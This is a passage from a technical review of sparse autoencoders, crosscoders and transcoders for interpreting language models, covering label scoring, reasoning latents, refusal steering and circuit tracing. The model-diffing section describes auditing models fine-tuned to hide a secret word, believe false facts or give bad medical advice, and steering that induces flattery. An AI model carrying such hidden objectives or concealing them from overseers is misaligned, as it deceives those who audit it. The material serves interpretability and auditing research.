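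The 6% figure is hard to extend to the whole dictionary, however. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 latents and dropped nearly four-fifths of them because they either fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text around the key token was cut to ten tokens on each side. The remaining latents were common and had local triggers, so the rare latents that are supposedly easiest to label went largely untested.

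Sensitivity also falls as dictionaries get wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to scale better. One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general latent such as "math" does not fire because a more specific one such as "algebra" fires instead.

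### Scoring without a written label

Some latents may have a meaning that people can recognise but not sum up in a sentence. Paulo and Belrose, of EleutherAI, therefore test latents with an odd-one-out task. The judge sees five short passages, four on which the latent fires at a similar strength and one on which it does not fire, and has to pick out the one that differs. A random guess is right 20% of the time.

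Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges themselves, testing 56 latents from dictionaries for SmolLM2 135M, a very small model. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time for the strongest activations. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as the humans did, with a correlation of 0.85, though its scores were generally lower. This agreement is some reassurance about automated scoring, at least on this task, because it suggests that the models aren't relying on patterns too convoluted for people to see.

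They also ran a version in which the latent fires on all five passages, but at a different strength on one. If a latent were an on-off signal for a single concept, nobody should be able to find the odd passage except by guessing. When four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. Strong and weak firings of a latent often look different, then, and a label written from the strong ones won't fit the rest. Like ordinary label tests, the original odd-one-out task rarely detects cases where a latent fails to fire on its own topic, because the passage on which it doesn't fire is rarely about that topic.

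Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, avoid labels in another way. They start from texts already sorted by concept and measure how differently a latent, or a raw neuron, behaves on each concept. Their score is based on the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions of activations, P and Q:

distance = √( ½·KL(P‖A) + ½·KL(Q‖A) ), where A is the average of P and Q

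KL is also the divergence measure used in fine-tuning Gemma Scope 2. With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If we count only whether a latent fires, one that fires on every chess passage and no cookery passage gets a distance of 1. The patchy latent that fires on a fifth of chess passages gets 0.33, so the distance does penalise false negatives.

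Fereidouni and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek R1 on five datasets and found that SAE latents separate concepts better than neurons do. This supports the original argument for dictionaries, that they are easier to interpret than neurons, but it doesn't show whether a particular label is right.

### The "reasoning" latents of a DeepSeek model

A reader can tell from a passage whether it is about chess. But a label like "reflection" or "self-correction" refers to a process, and the text contains only traces of that process. The dispute over "reasoning" latents is about whether they correspond to the process or to its traces in the text.

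Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. They trained an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 19, using equal parts ordinary chat data and reasoning traces. To find latents involved in reasoning, they compared R1's written reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems. They picked ten words, such as "wait" and "maybe", that are much more common in R1's reasoning and seem to signal hesitation or a change of course.

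They then ranked all the latents by a measure called ReasonScore. Around each of the ten words they took a window running from two tokens before it to three tokens after. In simplified notation,

ReasonScore = (share inside the windows) · H^0.7 − (share outside the windows)

A latent's share is its average activation divided by the sum of the averages for all latents. H measures how evenly the latent responds to the ten words. It is 1 if the latent responds equally to all of them, about 0.3 if it responds equally to two, and 0 if it responds to only one. The formula therefore favours latents that activate more around many of the words than elsewhere.

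Galichin and colleagues read examples for the top 200 latents and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with each one on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, adding the latent's direction at twice its maximum observed activation. Nine latents raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it slightly, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They then tested those nine, plus one that shortened the model's answers, on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The table gives results for three of them, with accuracy based on a majority vote over four answers.

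| Steered latent | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Thinking tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

The gain of 13.4 points for latent 61104 on AIME 2024 is only four more correct answers, because the benchmark has 30 problems. The gains on MATH-500 are partly due to selection, since the nine latents were chosen as the best of 46 on that same benchmark. The gains on GPQA Diamond, of up to four points, don't have this problem.

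Galichin and colleagues also argue that these latents appear only in a reasoning model. They trained an SAE on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and ordinary text, then fine-tuned the SAE in stages on the reasoning model and on reasoning text, checking at each stage for directions close to those of the 46 latents. They found none at the start or after changing only the model, 4% after changing only the text, and 60% or 51% after changing both, depending on the order. This counts against the idea that the latents merely detect words, since the base model processed the same words in the reasoning text. But a latent for "wait" could also point in a different direction in a model that has learned to continue differently after that word.

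### Testing them with a few words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to falsify claims of this kind. They count a latent as a genuine reasoning feature only if it fires reliably on reasoning from many domains, doesn't fire on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keeps firing when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

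They ran the tests in 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset. Most of the main configurations used Gemma 3 chat models with Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, and two used the DeepSeek model with Galichin and colleagues' own SAE. In each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into the web text. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation.

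Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded, depending on the configuration. That range includes effects as small as d = 0.2, a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, and Ma and colleagues classified each latent by its largest response to any of several ways of inserting the tokens. The breakdown varies a good deal, as these results with mathematics problems as the reasoning text show:

| Model and layer | Large effect (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | Small (0.2 to 0.5) | Negligible |
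|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 66% | 9% | 14% | 11% |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B, layer 19 | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |

The 90% figure alone overstates the result. Across the 14 configurations that used Gemma 3 or the DeepSeek model, 44% of the selected latents showed a large effect and 26% a negligible one. It is still fair to conclude that a few words are enough to activate many supposed reasoning latents.

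Up to 20 of the latents with negligible effects in each configuration went through a second test. Gemini 3 Pro looked at what activates a latent, guessed the pattern, and wrote text that fits the pattern but contains no reasoning. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that activate the latent most. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it raised the latent's activation above half of its maximum on real reasoning. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had ten rounds to find three false positives and three false negatives.

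None of the 248 latents passed, and the procedure classed 236 of them with high confidence as confounds. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of "We are given".

The false positives are damaging, because a latent for reasoning shouldn't fire at more than half strength on text without any. The false negatives are weaker evidence. Tian and colleagues found that latents in the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries miss about one in seven closely matched texts on average, so a determined search might find three misses for many ordinary latents. The definition is also strict, since a latent that tracked only backtracking would be a valuable find but could fail for not firing on other kinds of reasoning.

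### What remains open about reasoning

Ma and colleagues ranked latents by how well they separate two kinds of text, whereas Galichin and colleagues used ReasonScore, so Ma and colleagues' results don't directly refute the claims about the 46 latents. But the burden of proof is now on those claims, because ReasonScore selects latents by their activity around particular words, which is the confound at issue.

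The steering results don't settle the matter either. Ma and colleagues point to earlier work that raised scores on AIME-style problems by replacing the marker that ends a model's thinking with a word such as "wait". A latent that only made "wait" more likely could therefore improve accuracy while other parts of the model did the reasoning. Longer thinking can't fully explain the result for latent 61104, which had the best AIME score with slightly fewer tokens than usual, though four problems are too few to support a firm conclusion. When Ma and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with their own top three latents, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. Two of those scores are below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the steering may simply have broken the model's answers.

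Ma and colleagues also suggest why an SAE would find the cue and miss the reasoning process. Suppose an activation contains a cue word's direction at strength 1, and the rest of the reasoning has the same total strength but varies randomly over 100 other directions, at around 0.1 each. A penalty on strengths, like the one Galichin and colleagues used, in effect subtracts a fixed amount from every reading and sets small readings to zero. If that amount is 0.3, the SAE outputs 0.7 for the cue. Each of the other directions produces a nonzero output only when it exceeds three times its typical size, which happens 0.27% of the time, so on about three tokens in four the SAE outputs zero for all of them. This holds even if the dictionary contains all 101 directions. The argument assumes that reasoning varies over many directions in this way, which nobody has shown for a real model. If it does, the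 activation still contains the information that the SAE drops. Ma and colleagues accordingly say that their results don't rule out reasoning spread over many latents, or single latents that respond both to a cue and to some part of the reasoning.

A later experiment suggests that some of the missing information can be recovered. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5 9B, some on single tokens, as is standard, and others on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. In random samples of 1,000 latents, 17.2% of those in a standard BatchTopK dictionary tracked a concept that no surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. Averaging over chunks raised this to 34.8%. The team also tested whether the dictionaries could detect backtracking after the words that signal it were removed. Two token-level dictionaries detected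 less than 5% of cases, while the dictionary trained to reconstruct chunk averages detected 66%.

At least in this model, the activations carry information about backtracking that doesn't depend on words like "wait", and token-level dictionaries mostly fail to isolate it. However, Wang and colleagues measured this while a base model was reading text. Activations averaged over a whole passage may reflect a change of plan described in the passage without being something the model uses to change its own plans.

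## What have dictionaries revealed about what these models represent?

The strongest findings on open-weight models come from experiments that also changed the model's activations and measured the effect on its output, because a fitting label alone doesn't show that the model uses a latent. Most of these findings concern which names a model recognises, or what chat training and other fine-tuning change. In several cases, a simpler method has produced much the same result.

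### Latents for known and unknown names

A chat model asked about someone it knows nothing about may decline to answer or invent a reply. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents in Gemma 2 that track whether the model can recall facts about a name. They took the names of nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

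They then read the residual stream at the last token of each name, using Gemma Scope dictionaries at every layer, and gave each latent a separation score:

s = (fraction of known names on which it fires) − (fraction of unknown names on which it fires)

A latent that fires on 80% of known films and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75 for films, the difference between the two rates. To find latents for unknown names, the subtraction is reversed. Latents were ranked by their lowest score across the four types of name, so one that fired only on famous basketball players could not rank highly. Any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens was excluded. The highest-ranked latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top "known" latent fires on "Michael Jordan", while the top "unknown" latent fires on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men".

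As a further check, they tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. They also repeated the search on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries.

| Model | "Unknown" latent fires on new songs | "Known" latent fires on new songs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

The pattern is in the expected direction, but Gemma's "unknown" latent misses nearly half of the new songs. Some of their titles may have appeared in the training data anyway.

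These latents might instead track how predictable a token is, since the later words of a famous title are easy to guess. Ferrando and colleagues found correlations below 0.07 between the latents and token predictability on ordinary web text in all three models. For the "known" latent in Gemma 2 2B, this is weaker evidence against the predictability explanation than it seems, because a latent that fires on only 0.6% of tokens can't correlate strongly with something that varies from token to token. If we treat the latent as either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 across all tokens means that the tokens it fires on are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The "unknown" latent in the same model has a correlation of zero, so predictability explains it poorly.

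### Steering refusals and invented answers

The dictionaries came from the base model, but Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on the chat model, which Google had trained to decline some questions it can't answer. They asked it 100 questions about unknown names and added a latent's direction at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. When they added the "unknown" latent, Gemma 2 2B refused almost every question, whatever the type of name. When they instead edited the model's weights so that no component could write along this direction, refusals fell sharply. Together, the two results are good evidence that the direction matters for refusals.

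The evidence about invented answers is more limited. The chat model normally refuses to answer questions about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when steered with the "known" latent. Across the 100 questions, that latent reduced refusals only slightly in Gemma 2 2B and not at all in Llama. Effects were also weaker in Gemma 2 9B than in the 2B model.

The steering was strong, with a vector about twice as long as the residual stream's. In one example, Gemma 2 2B was asked about Leo Barnhorst, a real player it didn't know, and said without steering that he was born in Berlin. Moderate steering made it say it had no access to such information, but at higher strengths it described him as a footballer, and eventually its replies became incoherent.

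Ferrando and colleagues also found a plausible mechanism by which the latents cause refusals. Attention heads, the components of an attention block, each move information between tokens. Some heads in later layers retrieve facts about a name, and they attend more to known names than to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" latent to a known name reduced this attention more than adding nine out of ten random latents did. In Gemma 2 9B, the top "unknown" latent had a larger effect than only one in ten random latents, though the second-ranked one had a larger effect than nine in ten.

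Researchers probably didn't need a dictionary to find the distinction between known and unknown names. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work by Gottesman and Geva, who trained probes on the residual stream at a name and found that the probes' performance tracked how accurately the model answered questions about it. The search for latents also relied on names already labeled known or unknown, and those labels could have been used to train a probe. Nobody has directly compared dictionaries and probes on this task. The dictionary did supply a direction that was learned without the labels and worked for all four types of name, and researchers could also check what the direction meant by looking at where it fired in other text.

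They used the same approach to look for signs that a model is about to make a mistake. In an older Gemma chat model, one latent fires on news reports in which a cause is still under investigation or details are undisclosed. Its activation just before the model answered separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### One dictionary for two models

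The known-name latents suggest that chat training reuses something already in the base model. To look for what chat training adds, researchers use a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models. (The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 instead cover several layers of one model.) Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

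A crosscoder's encoder reads both models' activations on the same text and produces a single list of strengths, f. Each latent j then has two directions, one for each model:

base reconstruction = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base) + constant

chat reconstruction = Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat) + constant

If a latent is useful only for the chat model, its base direction should shrink to nothing. The usual measure compares the lengths of the two directions:

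Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

Δ is 0.5 when a latent's base and chat directions are equally long and 1 when the base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, which means its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction.

Early crosscoders penalised each latent's activation strength multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder vectors. With this penalty, 3,176 latents in Gemma 2 2B appeared to be chat-only. Most of them were misclassified, and the penalty can cause this error in two ways.

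When the base model represents a concept more weakly than the chat model does, the penalty that makes an ordinary SAE's strengths too low can also shorten the base direction. If the concept is weak enough in the base model, the length falls to zero, and the dictionary no longer shows the concept there even though it is still present. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other problem, latent decoupling, can arise even when both models represent a concept identically. Suppose a "recipe" concept has strength 3 and a direction of length 1 in each model. A shared latent has a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent together have the same penalty, 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6, and reconstruct the activations equally well. The training loss is therefore the same for both solutions, and if the dictionary learns the separate latents, "recipe" will look like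 a concept that chat training created.

BatchTopK, which limits how many latents are active, helps with both problems. It doesn't directly penalize the lengths, and the shared "recipe" latent counts as one latent toward the limit, while the pair counts as two.

### Which chat latents survived

To find the false latents, Minder and colleagues scaled each chat-only latent's chat direction to best fit the base model's activations when the latent fires. They did the same for the chat model, then divided the base model's scaling factor by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the concept, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. Calculating separate ratios for the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error distinguishes the two problems, because shrinkage leaves the concept in the error, while decoupling puts it in the reconstruction.

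The table counts a latent as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Models compared | Chat-only or new, strength penalty | False | Chat-only or new, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
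| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

Besides being more cautious, BatchTopK finds more latents that pass a strict cut-off. Minder and colleagues tested the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ from the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, and 301 passed a cut-off of 0.2, compared with 13 of the 3,176 from the older design. But neither kind of crosscoder can distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations.

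Many of the surviving latents relate to things a chat assistant has to handle. One reaches an activation of 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it responds mainly to questions about the model itself. Another fires when the user says something false. Several relate to refusals but have different triggers. One of these responds to requests for harmful instructions, while another doesn't fire on a question about building a bomb but does fire on a remark about disliking French people.

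Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions still were from those of the real chat model. Over the first few tokens of a reply, adding every latent closed 78% of the gap. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ, the top half closed 50% and the bottom half only 6%, so Δ picks out latents that matter when BatchTopK is used. With the older penalty, the latents with the highest Δ did no better than the others.

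Adding every latent closed 59% of the gap over whole replies, and replacing only the reconstruction error with the chat model's closed slightly more. The crosscoder therefore captures the start of a reply better than the rest, and its dictionary misses much of what chat training changed.

About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's message from the reply. This suggested a test without a dictionary, which used the chat model's whole activation at those tokens and the base model's activation everywhere else. The swap closed as much of the gap between the two models as the top half of the latents did, or slightly more. It can therefore locate much of the effect of chat training, but it can't separate the refusal of harmful instructions from the response to a stereotype, as the dictionary did.

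### What further training does to Gemma 3

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, applied the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, each fine-tuned on a different task. Three of the copies trained on 2,000 examples and the fourth on only 50. Chopra kept the dictionaries fixed and compared the model before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. These are the results at the end of training, with dictionaries of 262k latents:

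| Training task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (50 examples) | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The activations barely change direction, while the latents change a good deal, especially in the later layer. Chopra concludes that the stable activations hide a large change in meaning, but the same numbers could arise simply because a large part of every activation is constant. Suppose each activation has a constant part of length 5 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 1 that depends on the text. If training turned the second part by 90 degrees, the similarity between the old and new activations would still be 25/26,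 or 0.96. An SAE can absorb the constant part into its constant vector, so its latents would mostly reflect the part that turned. Subtracting the average activation before comparing would reveal such a change without a dictionary. Chopra also didn't test how much a random shift of the same size would change the latents.

Chopra also reports that training on refusals is the only case that disrupts more latents in layer 7 than in layer 22, with 30 compared to 10. The analysis finds the main directions in which the activations moved, selects those that switch unusually many latents on or off, and lists the ten most affected latents for each. The difference therefore reflects only that it selected three directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. Chopra also claims that fine-tuning on inference disturbs latents for computer code, which make up 40% of those listed in layer 22. This is based on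 four latents out of ten, whose automatic labels GPT-5.4-mini sorted into categories. Chopra did not test whether any of these latents affected the fine-tuned models' answers.

That matters because latents in Gemma 3 1B often do poorly on causal tests. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares ablations of latents tied to a single token with size-matched random controls. With Gemma Scope dictionaries, the difference was statistically significant in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B but in only 9 of the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B. With BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma 3 1B, it was significant in 18 of 25 layers, so the weak result is partly due to the dictionary.

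Another approach, stage-wise model diffing, lets the dictionary change along with the model. As described in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, researchers continue training an existing SAE on the fine-tuned model and track how each latent's direction moves. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Llama Scope dictionaries and a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to answer questions about images. The team selected latents that responded to images and were in the quarter whose directions had turned furthest. About 5% of latents met both criteria, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the model changed, because a quarter of latents would meet the second criterion however little they had turned. The method is better suited to listing candidates, and the team narrowed theirs to latents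 that fire more often on questions about where objects are.

### Traces that need no dictionary

For some fine-tuned models, subtracting activations is enough to reveal traces of the fine-tuning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) studied 33 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking, giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text, subtracted one model's activations from the other's at the middle layer, and averaged the differences for each of the first five tokens.

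To interpret the resulting vectors, they inserted them into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token and looked at which tokens came out. They also steered the model with the vectors. For a Gemma 3 1B model trained on the false baking facts, the tokens included "Culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began describing a method for baking cakes.

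The team then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the broad purpose of 30 of the 33 (91%). An agent without the results identified 39% with 50 chances.

The traces affect what the models predict. Replacing the activation along the difference vector with its value in the original model worsened predictions of the fine-tuning text. In the Qwen and Llama models tested, it also improved predictions of ordinary text, which fits the team's view that the traces are a form of overfitting. In Gemma 3 1B, the effect on ordinary text was no larger than for comparison vectors.

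The method works because the training was so narrow. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. For the false-fact models, mixing in as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text was enough to make the agent fail, although it sometimes also weakened the model's belief in the false facts.

These results set a high bar for dictionaries tested on similar models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a crosscoder that reserves some latents for differences between the models. In all ten narrowly trained models tested, it found a relevant latent that also passed a steering check. An earlier design succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. This is a clear improvement over the other crosscoders, but it doesn't show that a crosscoder was needed, since subtraction also works well on such models. *Diff Mining* describes an even simpler method that doesn't use activations.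 It looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model makes more or less likely than the original does, including on unrelated text.

### Comparing Llama with Qwen

Subtraction only makes sense for models that share a starting point. Llama and Qwen were trained separately, so a given coordinate means something different in each, and they also split text into tokens differently. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B using a crosscoder. They divided its latents in advance into shared ones, ones that can only reconstruct Llama's activations, and ones that can only reconstruct Qwen's, then trained it on 100 million pairs of activations matched by the text they covered.

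Before looking for differences between the models, the researchers checked that the shared latents corresponded across the two. They took a direction, found without the crosscoder, that makes Llama flatter the user, and used the shared latents to translate it into Qwen's activation space. Steering Qwen with the translated direction produced similar flattery.

One Qwen-only latent was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Steering it up produced censorship and pro-government answers on sensitive topics, and steering it down stopped them. Steering a Llama-only latent up produced claims of American superiority, but steering it down had no interpretable effect, so the evidence for that latent is weaker. In a second comparison, the method found a latent in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

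A latent in the Qwen-only group belongs to Qwen by construction, so its place there isn't evidence that Llama lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore trained a separate linear map between the two models' activations, used it to transfer latents' directions from one model to the other, and steered both models with them. A language model judged how similar the results were. Latents from the exclusive groups were more likely to behave differently in the other model than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. On artificial data, where the truly exclusive features were known, the new design usually found more of them but also wrongly marked more latents as exclusive.

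The crosscoder pointed to political censorship in Qwen without anyone specifying the topic in advance, though anyone who already suspected it could have found it by asking the right questions. The standard crosscoder found only one version of the party latent, which was less exclusive. These results make a better case for using a dictionary than the narrow fine-tuning experiments do, although Jiralerspong and Bricken didn't test whether their linear map, or an agent questioning both models, could have uncovered the same differences.

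## What do circuits traced through learned features show?

Researchers trace circuits to explain how a model gets from a name in the prompt to a refusal several layers later, which they can't learn just from knowing that a latent affects refusals. A circuit is a set of latents at different layers, together with the links through which earlier latents drive later ones. In some circuits, researchers found evidence for intermediate steps by editing the model. But two kinds of dictionary can give very different circuits for the same prediction, and researchers can't tell from the usual scores which circuit the model uses.

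### Circuits built from SAE latents

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced circuits through SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B and in Pythia, a family of small research models. They estimated the importance of each latent from a slope:

effect of a change ≈ (change in the latent) × (slope of the output with respect to the latent)

If a latent has an activation of 4, and each extra unit raises the model's preference for "is" over "are" by 0.5, ablating the latent should lower that preference by about 2. This approximation avoids rerunning the model for every latent. In a circuit for predicting "to" on the *Sparse Feature Circuits* website, one latent promotes "to" after words that can take an infinitive, and another fires on the objects of verbs or prepositions and promotes "to" there.

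Marks and colleagues also used latents to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier, with a procedure they call SHIFT. The classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies, but gender and profession are correlated in its training data, so it can do well by learning gender instead. A person inspects the latents that the classifier relies on and ablates those irrelevant to the task. This made the classifier generalise better and required no labelled examples that go against the correlation.

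Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies works about as well as SHIFT. The cue was in a few obvious words, so the task was easier than it had seemed. SHIFT might still help when nobody can list the words that carry a cue, but this experiment doesn't test that.

Circuits of this kind are also limited because an effect measured on one text may not hold on another. Thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, separate an SAE latent before a feed-forward block from one after it, so the slope of the later latent with respect to the earlier one changes from text to text. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one text. That measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether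 Polish surnames always do.

### Transcoders

A transcoder gets around the problem by standing in for the feed-forward block. It has the same structure as an SAE, but its output ŷ is a prediction of the block's output y, made from the block's input x. Training minimises

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on f(x))

Each latent has an input direction, e, which determines what activates it, and an output direction, d, which it adds to the residual stream. Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the same layer of Pythia 410M, without knowing which was which. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's, so the change of target didn't seem to reduce interpretability.

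A skip transcoder adds a linear shortcut from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The shortcut handles whatever part of the block's work is linear, which leaves the latents to account for the rest.

A cross-layer transcoder covers the whole model at once. Its latents read the stream at one layer but can write to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and of every later one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the predicted output at layer ℓ as

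ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) f(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Cross-layer transcoders are meant to avoid long chains of near-duplicate latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a path of seven latents that were all about Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version needed only latents in layer 1. Cross-layer transcoders are larger, however. A model with 26 layers needs 26 decoders for single-layer transcoders and 26 × 27 / 2 = 351 for a cross-layer one. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

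### The weight of one edge

When transcoders replace all the feed-forward blocks, the only nonlinear steps left between two latents are attention and normalisation. An attention head multiplies the streams of earlier tokens by a fixed matrix and adds up the results, weighted by how much attention each token gets. Those weights depend on the text, but the head becomes linear if researchers hold them at their values from a given prompt. Normalisation divides the stream by a measure of its size, and holding that divisor fixed makes normalisation linear too.

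The strength of a link then follows in one step. Before its threshold applies, a target latent t has the reading e_t · x plus a constant. The stream x is a sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have written, including the contribution a_s·d_s of a source latent s with activation a_s. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the source's share of the reading is

edge from s to t = a_s · (d_s · e_t)

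The part in brackets is the same for every text, and only a_s varies. If the source is at an earlier token, the edge through an attention head is a_s · p · (M d_s · e_t), where M is the head's matrix and p is its attention weight on that token.

Suppose a stream has three numbers, and a target has input direction (1, 0.5, −2) and a threshold of 1. One source has activation 3 and output direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of its output direction with the target's input direction is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1, so the edge is 3 × 1 = 3. A second source has activation 2 and output direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), which gives a dot product of 0.3 − 1.6 = −1.3 and an edge of 2 × (−1.3) = −2.6. If everything else contributes 1.7, the target's reading is 3 − 2.6 + 1.7 = 2.1. This is above the threshold, so the target is active at 2.1.

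Ablating the first source lowers the target's reading by 3, to −0.9, which switches the target off. The target's activation falls by only 2.1 because it can't go below zero. The edges into a latent therefore add up exactly to its reading, but they only approximately predict the effect of an edit.

Most work traces circuits one prompt at a time rather than ignoring the activations and drawing a single map of the model from the bracketed terms. Ameisen and colleagues found that such a map works poorly because many latents with a large dot product never fire on the same text, so the link between them has no effect.

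### From a prompt to an attribution graph

The trace of a single prompt is called an attribution graph. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues first replace every feed-forward block with transcoder latents. Errors in this replacement model build up from layer to layer. For an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, the best replacement, with 10 million latents, had the same top next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

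For a given prompt, researchers then freeze attention and normalisation and add an error node for the part of each feed-forward output that the transcoder misses. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output exactly. The error nodes would ensure this however bad the transcoder was, so the match isn't evidence for the circuit.

The graph contains the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error nodes and the likeliest output tokens, joined by edges that often number in the millions. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

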